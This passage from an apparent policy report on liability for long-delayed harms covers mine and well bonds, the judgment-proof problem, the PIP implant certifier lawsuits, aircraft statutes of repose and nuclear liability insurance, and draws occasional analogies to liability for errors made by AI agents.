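A mine can pass the vegetation test and still pollute later. Some coal and the rock around it contain pyrite, an iron sulphide that produces sulphuric acid when mining exposes it to air and water. The acid dissolves metals from the rock and carries them into streams. It may not reach the surface until water has filled the old workings or seeped through the loose fill, which can take years. The pollution can then continue for decades or longer.

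If the acid appears before the final release, the regulator can refuse to return the rest of the bond. But in the $1 million example, the company may already have recovered $600,000, and the remaining $400,000 would last little more than four years if treating the water costs $100,000 a year. Refusing release also keeps the company responsible, but that helps only while the company has money. If the acid appears after the final release, the regulator has no bond left to collect.

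A trust fund suits a permanent cost better, because it can pay for each year's treatment out of investment income and never has to release its capital. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, the $100,000 treatment bill needs a fund of $2.5 million. If the return is only 3%, the fund should have held about $3.3 million. A trust therefore avoids the risk of releasing the money too early, but it can run short if the financial forecast is wrong.

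Federal rules for gold, copper and other hard-rock mines on public land separate the cost of long-term water treatment from other clean-up costs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the limitations on the amount by which BLM may reduce* allows the Bureau of Land Management to release up to 60% of the ordinary guarantee for part of a site after the operator has finished the earthworks and treated leached material. This release schedule does not apply to any fund set up for long-term water treatment. Pennsylvania has used similar trusts for polluted water from coal mines.

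### Bonds for wells on federal land

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it and restore the land around it, because an open well can leak into the soil, groundwater and air. On federal land, the Bureau of Land Management holds the operator's bond. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, down slightly from $2,207 in 2008.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that cleaning up a well costs $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end, according to Petroleum News. Fewer than 1% of the bonds would have covered $145,000. GAO judged about 84% of the bonds likely to be too low, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report urges BLM to increase bonds for onshore federal leases*. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) identified 89 new "orphaned" wells, which their operators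 had not cleaned up and whose bonds were too small to pay for the work.

The bonds were low because the legal minimums dated from the 1950s and 1960s and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. An operator could cover one lease with $10,000, or all its federal leases in a state with $25,000, regardless of the number or depth of its wells. In 2024 the bureau raised the minimums to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state. It also stopped accepting nationwide bonds, which had covered all of a company's federal leases for as little as $150,000.

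Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, puts the average clean-up cost at $71,000 per well. At that cost, the two statewide minimums would cover the following shares of an operator's bill.

| Wells in the state | Cost of cleaning up all of them | Share covered by $25,000 | Share covered by $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $355,000 | 7% | All of it |
| 50 | $3.55 million | 0.7% | 14% |
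| 500 | $35.5 million | 0.07% | 1.4% |

Even the higher minimum bond covers the clean-up of only seven average wells. The 2024 rule therefore made a large difference to small operators, but left most of the risk from large ones uncovered unless the bureau asked them for larger bonds.

Many existing bonds have not yet had to meet the new minimum. Operators had until June 2026 to increase their statewide bonds, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline* was meant to give them another year. In June 2026, the bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning the minimums to $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. The change was still a proposal when public comments closed on 24 August.

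The bureau argues that high bonds tie up capital and that small operators may be unable to get them, because sureties demand large collateral and high premiums. It concedes that lower minimum bonds could weaken operators' incentive to restore their sites, but says it can manage this risk by reviewing every bond at least every five years and raising those that are too low. Under its current policy, an operator with more than half its wells idle must provide a bond for the full clean-up cost.

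These reviews are stricter than the old ones, but they may come too late. A company whose wells are running dry is the most likely to need a larger bond and the least able to buy one. If it refuses to increase its bond, the bureau can bar it from new leases, but that is a weak threat to an operator about to close. The bureau already had the power to raise individual bonds between 2008 and 2018, yet the average bond barely changed.

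WELC (2026), an environmental law group, objects that the proposal would violate the legal requirement for adequate bonds before drilling. Some landowners have protested too. KFGO's *Interior's oil rule changes silence landowners, put land at risk, groups say* (2026) describes Donald Nelson, a North Dakota farmer who owns the surface of land where the federal government owns the minerals underneath. If an operator abandons a well there, it stays on the farm until somebody pays to plug it.

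But the people exposed to the damage do not always want higher bonds. In a later GAO report, many tribal and federal officials said the minimum bonds on tribal land were too low to cover the clean-up of a typical well. Several tribes nevertheless worried that higher bonds would discourage companies from leasing their land.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed this with a simple model. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the loss if one happens. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a company whose assets y are less than L can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, and generally takes too little care.

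In Shavell's example, an injurer has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. A $4,000 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%. It is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by $10,000. Under strict liability, however, it reduces the injurer's expected payment by only $3,000, from $4,500 to $1,500, so the injurer skips it.

A negligence rule works better in this example because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. The precaution then saves the whole $4,500 expected payment and is worth its $4,000 cost. The advantage disappears if the injurer has only $20,000 in assets, because the expected payment without the precaution is then $3,000, less than the precaution costs.

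The same injurer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for the $70,000 that the injurer could never have paid. Compulsory insurance solves this, but it may make carelessness worse if the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. A bond is different because the company has its own money at stake, or owes the surety whatever the surety pays.

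Shavell also considered requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but warned that this could exclude some that ought to operate. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but its expected loss might be only $100,000 because accidents are rare. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out owners who could easily pay the expected loss. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) repeats the concern about excluding companies with few assets.

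The Bureau of Land Management makes a similar argument in defence of small operators, but the argument is weaker for wells than for chemical plants, because every well eventually needs plugging, while a plant may never have an accident. An operator that can never find $71,000 for an average well cannot pay even the expected cost of owning it.

### Selling old wells to weak owners

A low bond can also make an old well worth more to an owner who can't pay for the clean-up than to one who can. Suppose a well will earn another $50,000 and then cost $71,000 to clean up. A large oil company that expects to pay for the clean-up will lose $21,000 on it. A small company with no other assets can collect the $50,000, abandon the well, forfeit a $10,000 lease bond and keep $40,000. Both companies gain from a sale at any price below $40,000, and the public has to pay the remaining $61,000 of the clean-up.

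With a bond of $71,000, the small company would face the same $21,000 loss and would pay nothing for the well. Holding former owners responsible would also discourage the sale, because the large company could no longer get rid of the cost by selling. Shavell discusses a similar remedy, extending liability to people or companies with some control over the injurer. If a well is sold several times, however, a former owner may have closed by the time it stops producing.

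Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied a related way of escaping liability in other industries. They argued that large companies would hand their most dangerous work to small, separate firms when the harm was likely to be both expensive and slow to appear. A company has a strong reason to avoid paying for expensive harm, and more time to arrange this if the harm appears slowly. If a worker breathes a harmful dust in 1970 and falls ill in 1995, the small firm that employed the worker may have paid out its profits and closed long before.

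To test this, they ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes the *Borel* asbestos decision of 1973. A later version of the work, Ringleb and Wiggins's chapter *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, links changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. It concludes that companies may be divesting dangerous work on a significant scale.

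The result fits the theory, but entry figures show only that small firms appeared, not that larger companies created or hired them to avoid damages. A company might also hire a specialist because the specialist does the work better or more cheaply.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* looked at pollution releases rather than the number of companies. It compared American states over time as they introduced their own versions of Superfund, some with strict liability and some without. After allowing for the possibility that states with many spills adopt stricter laws in response, the study found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. Strict liability therefore seems to have done some good despite the judgment-proof problem. However, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes even if their number did not grow, and a small firm can cause a great deal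 of damage.

### Bonds for risks nobody has seen before

A coal regulator can use earlier mines to estimate how large a bond should be. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) considers activities with no such history. A company has little private incentive to look for serious hidden harm from a new product, because no market puts a price on damage that nobody has yet imagined. Perrings used thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, as the model of such a harm.

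In 1990 Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed an assurance bond. A company would deposit enough to cover the worst damage that currently seemed possible, and would get money back as evidence showed that the real damage would be smaller. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company and gives it a reason to pay for research. If the worst case is $1 million and tying up that money costs 5% a year, the bond costs the company $50,000 a year. A study that convinced the regulator to lower its worst-case estimate to $200,000 would save the company $40,000 a year. The company would also have a reason to commission reassuring studies, so the regulator would need its own experts to check them.

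*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on earlier economic research on bonds that workers post against shirking. It identifies moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as obstacles to environmental bonds. The shortage of cash is especially serious for an assurance bond, because the amount depends on the worst case. A company that could easily afford the expected damage might still be unable to raise the deposit, like the owner of Shavell's chemical plant.

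Moral hazard can affect the holder of the bond as well as the company. An employer who holds a worker's deposit can profit by falsely accusing the worker of shirking, and a regulator that can keep forfeited bonds may be too slow to return a company's money. An independent holder and clear tests for when to release the bond would reduce this risk, but clear tests are hardest to write for harms that nobody has seen before.

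Shogren and colleagues used pollution from farms as their main example. Fertiliser runs off many fields into the same river, so a regulator may be able to measure the damage without knowing whose bond to take. A coal regulator inspecting a hillside restored by a single company rarely has this problem. The proposed deposits for AI agents would raise the same problem whenever several agents have changed the same record.

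## The certificate behind the PIP breast implants

A clean-up bond may be too small, but it at least gives the regulator some money, whereas a certificate sets none aside. Someone harmed by a certified product can collect from the certifier only by persuading a court that the certifier was careless and owed them a duty of care. Tens of thousands of women have tried this over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), and French and German courts reached opposite conclusions about the same certifier.

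### Seven years of unapproved gel

To sell implants in the EU, PIP needed the CE mark, and to get the mark it had to hire a "notified body", a certifier approved by a member state. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group. Most of the dates below come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 1997 | TÜV Rheinland approves PIP's quality system |
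| October 2002 | PIP begins to use an unapproved gel; TÜV Rheinland renews its approval on the 17th |
| 15 March 2004 | TÜV Rheinland certifies the implant's design for five years |
| 24–26 November 2004 | Auditors visit PIP and notice nothing wrong |
| 1 December 2008 | A surgeon in Germany fits Elisabeth Schmitt's implants |
| 14 March 2009 | The design certificate expires |
| 27 May 2009 | TÜV Rheinland issues a new one |
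| 16 March 2010 | French inspectors arrive and find the unapproved gel |
| 30 March 2010 | PIP goes into liquidation |

The discovery lag for the earliest of these implants was almost seven and a half years. Once inspectors had found the gel, the authorities halted sales on 29 March 2010, only thirteen days after the inspection began, according to the French health authorities' report, *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants might rupture early.

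DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* puts the number of women affected at about 300,000 in 65 countries. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, later put it at about 400,000, including 30,000 in France, and reported that the French regulator had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures. Women whose implants had not ruptured could also be harmed, because part of the injury began with the discovery that the implants were faulty. More than 1,600 of the first claimants wanted €16,000 each, partly for distress and anxiety, and anyone who followed the ministry's advice had to have another operation.

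### What the auditors looked at

TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's procedures for designing, making and checking implants, and a file describing their design. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the company's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice.

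The warnings gave PIP's employees time to hide the unapproved gel, which they did only when they knew an audit was coming. They also deleted purchases of that gel from the company's computer records, but they did not falsify the records for the approved gel, which came from a supplier called Nusil. Criminal investigators found that PIP's purchases from Nusil fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the certified implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

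Anyone who compared PIP's gel purchases with its implant production could therefore have seen that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil silicones, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate all of these and then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland also pointed out that the rupture rate had stayed at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and had risen only in late 2009.

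The rupture figures are a fair defence against the charge of ignoring complaints. The argument about stock is weaker, because leftover gel might explain one year of low purchases but hardly explains a year with no purchases and three years' worth of output, after purchases had collapsed.

### Schmitt and the duty to be alert

Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland had a contract with PIP, not with her, and that bringing patients into the contract would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. It also thought regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

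Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required. That court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) holds that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. However, the notified body also had to decide whether a certificate should stay in force, and it could not do that if it was free to ignore evidence that a device might not comply. When it had such evidence, it had to take every step necessary to find out whether the device complied.

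The judges left open what counts as evidence. It could mean only a complaint or an official warning, in which case a certifier that examined very little would rarely have to do more. It could also include anything a careful auditor would have noticed in the records already under review.

The Court also accepted that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but it did not conclude that patients could sue a careless certifier. The directive did not mention such a right, so the question was left to each country's law. The directive required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but the Court did not consider this enough to imply a right to compensation. The insurance does not help a patient if her country's courts find that the certifier owes her nothing.

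### Opposite answers in Germany and France

German courts have consistently ruled in favor of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, as well as one from the Federal Court of Justice. The last pending German claim ended in 2023. The company says Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts have also rejected claims.

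French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found it liable to about 1,700 women and ordered it to pay them provisional sums. *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015), in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that the company had paid €5.8 million by July 2015, when the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that it was not at fault. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision in October 2018. A government reply to the Assemblée nationale explains that the appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch between gel and implants.

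In the meantime, the Toulon court had awarded another 20,000 women €3,000 each, a total of €60 million, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in January 2017. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) upheld the certifier's liability but allowed only 13,456 women to proceed with their claims. At €3,000 each, their provisional payments came to about €40 million. The court rejected the claims of 6,205 others, almost a third of the total, because their documents did not prove that their implants were the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

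The first full assessments were higher, with the Aix court awarding 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each in February 2023, an average of €16,555. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) attributes these figures to the women's lawyers, who expected the ruling to serve as a benchmark for other victims.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation applied the wider reading of the Schmitt ruling and confirmed that both TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary, which had taken part in the audits, were at fault. The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had visited PIP's purchasing department. The missing gel purchases should therefore have prompted an unannounced visit. A phone call to Nusil would have exposed the fraud, and so would an unannounced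 visit, because the staff would have had no time to hide the gel.

The German courts had worked from a different account of the facts, in which the auditors never inspected business records. This may partly explain the split, but Schmitt would have lost anyway under the German appeal court's view of whom the certifier had to protect. TÜV Rheinland emphasises that the French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That does not contradict the civil rulings, since TÜV Rheinland could have been both deceived and careless.

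### Which implants the certifier must pay for

The May 2023 ruling left the damages unsettled. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001 to March 2010, even though it also found that PIP did not switch gels until late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgment the parties can appeal again.

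The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had chosen a much later starting date. It granted provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000 but held the certifier responsible only from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. That excluded several hundred of about 2,500 women. The Cour de cassation overturned this limit as well.

The date from which the certifier is held responsible could decide a claim. A woman who received PIP implants in 2005 would be covered under the Aix court's dates but not under the Paris court's. If responsibility starts with the November 2004 audit, a woman who received hers in 2003 gets nothing from the certifier, even if they contained the same unapproved gel.

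Further rulings followed in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, say they confirmed that a certifier can be liable if the circumstances called for an inspection that could have exposed the defect. Fourteen years after the discovery, this principle was fairly well established in France, but many of the payments were still unsettled.

### Insurance that stopped at the French border

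The women pursued the certifier largely because the people who had committed the fraud could not pay. PIP was insolvent, and Le Quotidien du Médecin noted before the first Toulon judgment that PIP's former managers were too.

French law required PIP to carry liability insurance, and it had a policy with Allianz. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Allianz tried and failed to have the policy declared void because PIP had deceived it. An appeal court later held that Allianz had to compensate 29 patients but, according to the newspaper, refused compensation to two others, who had been operated on in Italy and Canada.

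The reason for the refusals was that the policy covered only damage in France, as LexBlog explains. A patient in Germany argued that this limit was unlawful discrimination by nationality. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-581/18* (2020) rejects the argument, because the general ban on such discrimination did not apply to this clause in a contract between a manufacturer and its insurer. If only 30,000 of at least 300,000 women were in France, the policy left out about nine in ten of the women. A German patient could therefore recover nothing from PIP, its insurer or its certifier, even though the law had required both PIP and the certifier to carry insurance. An AI agent's operator could have the same gap in its cover if it serves customers abroad.

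### Three questions about any certificate

The 2004 design certificate may have been accurate on the day of the examination, because the file described an implant with Nusil gel, but PIP made something else. A certificate for a management system, such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, leaves even more room for such a mismatch. A certificate for the agent itself, such as AIUC-1, can also become outdated if the operator changes the agent's permissions the next day.

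While the certificate was valid, TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had to inspect PIP periodically, respond to evidence of a problem and withdraw the certificate if necessary. It breached this continuing duty in November 2004, and most of the argument in the French courts was about what the duty required.

Schmitt lost her case because German courts held that the certifier owed her nothing. The design certificate in force when she had her operation expired a year before anyone discovered the fraud, but the courts would have ruled the same way if it had still been valid. In France, a certifier that was careless while its certificate was valid can still be liable years later if victims sue within the ordinary deadlines.

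Suppose an auditor certified the bookkeeping firm's invoicing agent in January 2027 for the rest of the year. The agent changed the supplier's bank details on 1 March, so the auditor could not have found the error in January. When the customer discovers the loss in 2029, its claim against the auditor depends on what the auditor had to do between March and December. If the auditor received a monthly list of changed bank details and ignored it, a court that followed the French reasoning might find the auditor at fault. If the auditor had agreed only to examine the agent in January, the customer would probably have no claim.

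### Surprise visits and longer records

In April 2017, two months after the Schmitt ruling, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation to replace the old directive. The regulation began to apply in May 2021. As adopted, it required certifiers to audit manufacturers at least once a year, and to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products during the visit. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, certifiers also had to check during the yearly audit, where appropriate, that the amount of material purchased matched the number of devices produced.

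That check could have exposed PIP at the November 2004 audit. The surprise visits alone might have taken longer to do so, because a manufacturer that started cheating just after one visit could have continued for almost five years before the next.

The regulation also required manufacturers of implants to keep their technical documents for at least 15 years after selling the last device, and patients had to receive a card identifying their implant. Such a card would have helped the 6,205 women who could not prove which model they had. Manufacturers needed enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to their size and the risk of their products. But the regulation did not give patients a right to compensation from a careless certifier, so a claim like Schmitt's would still depend on national law.

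## Legal cut-off dates for small aircraft and nuclear plants

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA) set a single nationwide cut-off for lawsuits over small aircraft. It barred most suits against a manufacturer over accidents that happen more than eighteen years after the aircraft's first delivery. GARA is a statute of repose, so the deadline can pass before the accident happens.

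### A fresh eighteen years for each new part

GARA covers aircraft built for fewer than twenty passengers, unless they are flying a scheduled passenger service. The eighteen years start when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. If a mechanic later fits a new part, another eighteen years begins for that part alone.

This second rule matters because small aircraft last a long time. The pilots' association AOPA put the fleet's average age at about 28 years, well past the cut-off, but pointed out that owners regularly replace parts on old airframes.

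In an invented case, a manufacturer delivers an aircraft in June 1995, and a mechanic fits a new fuel pump in June 2008. The aircraft crashes in June 2020, killing the pilot and injuring a passenger and a farmer on the ground. The legal cut-off date for the original aircraft was June 2013, but the cut-off date for the pump is June 2026.

| Cause of the crash | Pilot's family and passenger | Farmer |
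|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the original wing | Too late to sue the manufacturer | Can sue |
| Flaw in the 2008 fuel pump | Can sue the pump's maker | Can sue |

The farmer can sue in both cases because GARA does not apply to people who were not aboard. It does not apply to patients on an emergency flight either. Neither group chose to fly in an old aircraft, which may be why Congress protected them. Written warranties also remain enforceable, so a manufacturer that promised 25 years is still bound by that promise.

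Under the last exception, a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration, or withheld information it had to provide, and what it misrepresented or withheld contributed to the harm. A similar rule in Europe would have left PIP open to lawsuits, since it hid its gel from the auditors. But the American rule requires the claimant to state the specific facts when filing the suit, and the manufacturer may be the only one who has them.

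The Act cuts off claims by passengers and pilots, although President Clinton (1994), in his *Statement on Signing the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, called it a "limited measure" that preserved their legal rights. It also applied to every suit not yet filed when it became law. On that wording, someone hurt in a 1970 aircraft in July 1994 who had not yet sued lost the claim against the manufacturer within weeks of the crash.

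The length of the period was a political compromise. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, the original proposal was fifteen years, and a senator who had opposed it agreed to support a version with a longer period.

A rule like this could suit an AI agent, because developers replace an agent's parts far more often than mechanics replace an aircraft's. If the invoicing agent's developer installed a new model in 2028, a new period would begin for errors the new model caused, while liability for the old one would still end on its original date. The claimant would have to show which version made the mistake. Investigators can often recover the broken pump after a crash, but the bookkeeping firm would need logs from the day of the error to identify the version.

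### What GARA did for manufacturers

The industry was in serious trouble before GARA. Its deliveries fell 93%, from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna had decided to stop making piston-engined aircraft, and Piper had entered bankruptcy proceedings by 1991.

Manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits. Aircraft stay in use for decades, so a company that sold thousands a year in the 1970s and only a few hundred in the early 1990s had to pay for accidents in the old ones out of sales of the new ones. That would raise the price of a new aircraft and reduce sales further.

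The encyclopedia entry also lists possible causes other than lawsuits: a recession, rising interest rates, the loss of a tax credit for buyers and a market already full of usable second-hand aircraft. Cessna's return to piston aircraft after GARA passed fits the manufacturers' account, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery the law caused, because the economy was also improving in the mid-1990s.

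A legal cut-off date could in theory either raise or lower the number of accidents. A manufacturer that can no longer be liable for its old aircraft has less reason to look for flaws in them and warn owners. But owners and pilots can no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer after a crash, so they have more reason to maintain the aircraft and fly carefully. The second effect should be stronger where pilots' decisions cause most crashes, and the first where hidden design flaws do.

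According to AVweb's *GARA*, the law shifted much of the liability for accidents in old aircraft to pilots, mechanics, owners and parts makers, whose insurance may then cost more. If the injured passenger in the invented case cannot sue the manufacturer over the wing, a lawyer will look for a mechanic who should have noticed the flaw. A small repair shop is much more likely than an aircraft manufacturer to be judgment-proof, and if only the manufacturer was careless, the passenger gets nothing.

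### Water contamination in North Carolina

GARA protects bystanders. The Asheville residents who sued CTS were also bystanders, but North Carolina's ten-year limit barred their suit. They had some reason to expect help from federal law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That CERCLA Preemption Is Inapplicable to Statutes of Repose* explains that Congress added the discovery rule to Superfund because it was concerned about harms with long latency, and contaminated water was an obvious example.

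A federal appeals court accepted the residents' argument, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two (Barclay, 2015). The federal government had supported CTS's reading of the law in a brief (Department of Justice, 2015). According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tort Plaintiffs*, the Court found that the statute did not mention repose and that Congress seemed to have left it out deliberately. The Court said that if the residents were right, statutes of repose "would cease to serve any real function".

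This was a reasonable reading of the text, but it had a harsh result. The ten years ran from CTS's last act, the sale of the site in 1987, so they ended in 1997. Suppose a family bought a house nearby in 1998, drank from the well for ten years and then learned that solvents from the plant had contaminated it. That family could never have sued CTS. Testing the water on the day they moved in would have protected their health, but it would already have been too late to sue.

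Few people will be in exactly this position again. Only a handful of states had a relevant statute of repose at the time, and North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination from its statute, according to Barclay.

Congress later went further for people exposed to similar solvents in the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. The water had been contaminated for decades, and the state's ten-year limit hindered people who sued over it. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 set aside the old deadlines and gave people who had lived or worked at the base two years to bring a claim.

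These cases were easier to reopen because the defendant is the federal government. Congress was spending taxpayers' money on a harm that the government itself had caused. Reviving old claims against a private company would have been more like Superfund, because the company's insurers would have had to pay for a liability they had not priced. The victims were also military families with supporters in Congress, which helped. The Asheville residents faced the same kind of contamination in the same state but had no comparable law.

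### Thirty years for radiation injuries

Countries with nuclear power had a similar problem with cancer, which can appear decades after exposure to radiation. International treaties had given victims ten years from the accident to sue. Countries agreed to extend this to thirty years for death and personal injury by amending the Vienna Convention in 1997 and the Paris Convention in 2004.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) still sets a ten-year limit for other claims, such as those for contaminated land. A country can also require victims to sue within a set period of at least three years after they learn of the damage and who is responsible for it. This shorter deadline can end a claim early but cannot extend it past the thirty-year limit.

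The convention also makes the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, normally for at least €700 million per accident, and requires the operator to carry insurance or other financial security for that amount. The insurer cannot cancel without giving the authorities at least two months' notice. If the insurance is missing or too small, the country where the plant stands must provide the money, up to at least the same €700 million. A country may allow claims after thirty years only if it arranges cover for them, and those later claims cannot reduce what earlier claimants receive. The Johns-Manville asbestos trust had no such arrangement, and people who fell ill later received far less.

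For CTS and the English law firms, the right to sue and the money to pay claims ended on different dates. The Paris Convention deliberately makes the two end together, but someone still has to provide cover for years ten to thirty.

### Why insurers stopped at ten years

Insurers told the negotiators that they would not cover the extra twenty years. *Paris and Vienna Nuclear Liability Conventions* (Reitsma, 2004) explains their reasons in useful detail. It presents their side of the argument, as Reitsma worked for the Swiss Nuclear Insurance Pool, a group of insurers that share nuclear risks.

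The main difficulty is proving that radiation caused a cancer, because such a cancer looks like any other and more than a third of people get cancer anyway. Reitsma puts the share who die of it at about 25%. Suppose a leak exposes 100,000 people to a low dose. About 25,000 of them would have died of cancer without the leak, and the radiation causes another 50 deaths. For each of the 25,050 bereaved families, the chance that the leak caused the death is about 0.2%. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would have to reject every claim, including the 50 valid ones.

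An insurer would still have to pay lawyers and expert witnesses to contest the claims. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released only a tiny amount of radioactive gas, American insurers successfully resisted many doubtful claims, but at considerable cost. Even simple claims are expensive to handle in large numbers. When fallout from Chernobyl spoiled crops and disrupted travel in Germany, the government paid 300,000 claimants about DM 520 million. German insurers calculated that handling those claims would have cost them another DM 150 million, or 29 pfennigs for every mark of compensation.

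Insurers also worried about claims where no accident had happened. Nuclear plants routinely release tiny amounts of radioactive material, and regulators tend to tighten the limits over time. Someone who develops cancer could argue that the old limit must have been unsafe, since the regulator later lowered it. The longer the period for claims, the more often people can make this argument. AI standards are likely to tighten too, so an operator that met the 2027 standards could face the same argument in 2040.

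Reitsma's points about cost are persuasive, but linking a cancer to a leak is no easier after nine years than after twenty. A ten-year limit reduces disputes by excluding most of the cancers that radiation causes, along with the much larger number that it doesn't. It also excludes the people with the strongest cases, who received a high dose at the time and might not fall ill until fifteen years later.

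### Governments take over the later years

INDECS, which advised the British government, predicted in its *Preliminary Report for DECC* (2011) that insurers would eventually cover everything the revised conventions required, and that the difficulties would last perhaps two or three years.

Ten years later, the British nuclear insurance pool had increased the amount it could offer from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion. It still considered cover for injury claims between the tenth and thirtieth years "not yet commercially viable", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021).

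The government therefore offered to cover those claims itself. *HMG indemnity for a gap in nuclear market insurance* (Munby, 2021), a letter from a senior official to a parliamentary committee, describes the terms. From January 2022, the state would pay injury claims made ten to thirty years after an accident, up to €1.2 billion. Operators that wanted this cover had to pay a price calculated by the government's actuaries. The government would review the arrangement every year and end it if insurers offered a suitable alternative.

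In March 2026, insurers still could not cover the full amounts, according to an official letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026). Operators had taken up €960 million of the state's cover for the year.

Suppose a British plant has an accident in March 2026, and its operator has both private insurance and the government's cover.

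| Claim | Year of claim | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A worker with radiation sickness | 2027 | Private insurer |
| A farmer who finds contaminated soil | 2038 | Nobody, because the ten years ended in 2036 |
| A neighbour with cancer | 2048 | Government |
| Another neighbour with cancer | 2058 | Nobody, because the thirty years ended in 2056 |

Canada chose a similar solution. Meckbach (2013) reported that the government wanted to extend the period for claims to thirty years to cover latent illnesses such as cancer, but that insurers were unlikely to go beyond ten. The federal government was expected to reinsure the later claims, according to parliamentary proceedings on openparliament.ca.

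Some insurers have refused, but ELINI, a Belgian mutual for the nuclear industry, advertises capacity for the thirty-year period. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so if it charges too little, its members make up the difference. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for developers of the most advanced AI models, along with government backstops for the largest losses.

A government cannot predict cancers in 2050 any better than an insurer can, but it can survive a bad forecast by raising taxes or borrowing. Munby noted that the state had never paid a claim of this kind under its earlier, discretionary arrangement, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that this record gives little evidence of whether the charge is right. If the charge is too low, taxpayers are subsidising nuclear power without knowing by how much.

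### The American rule for nuclear accidents

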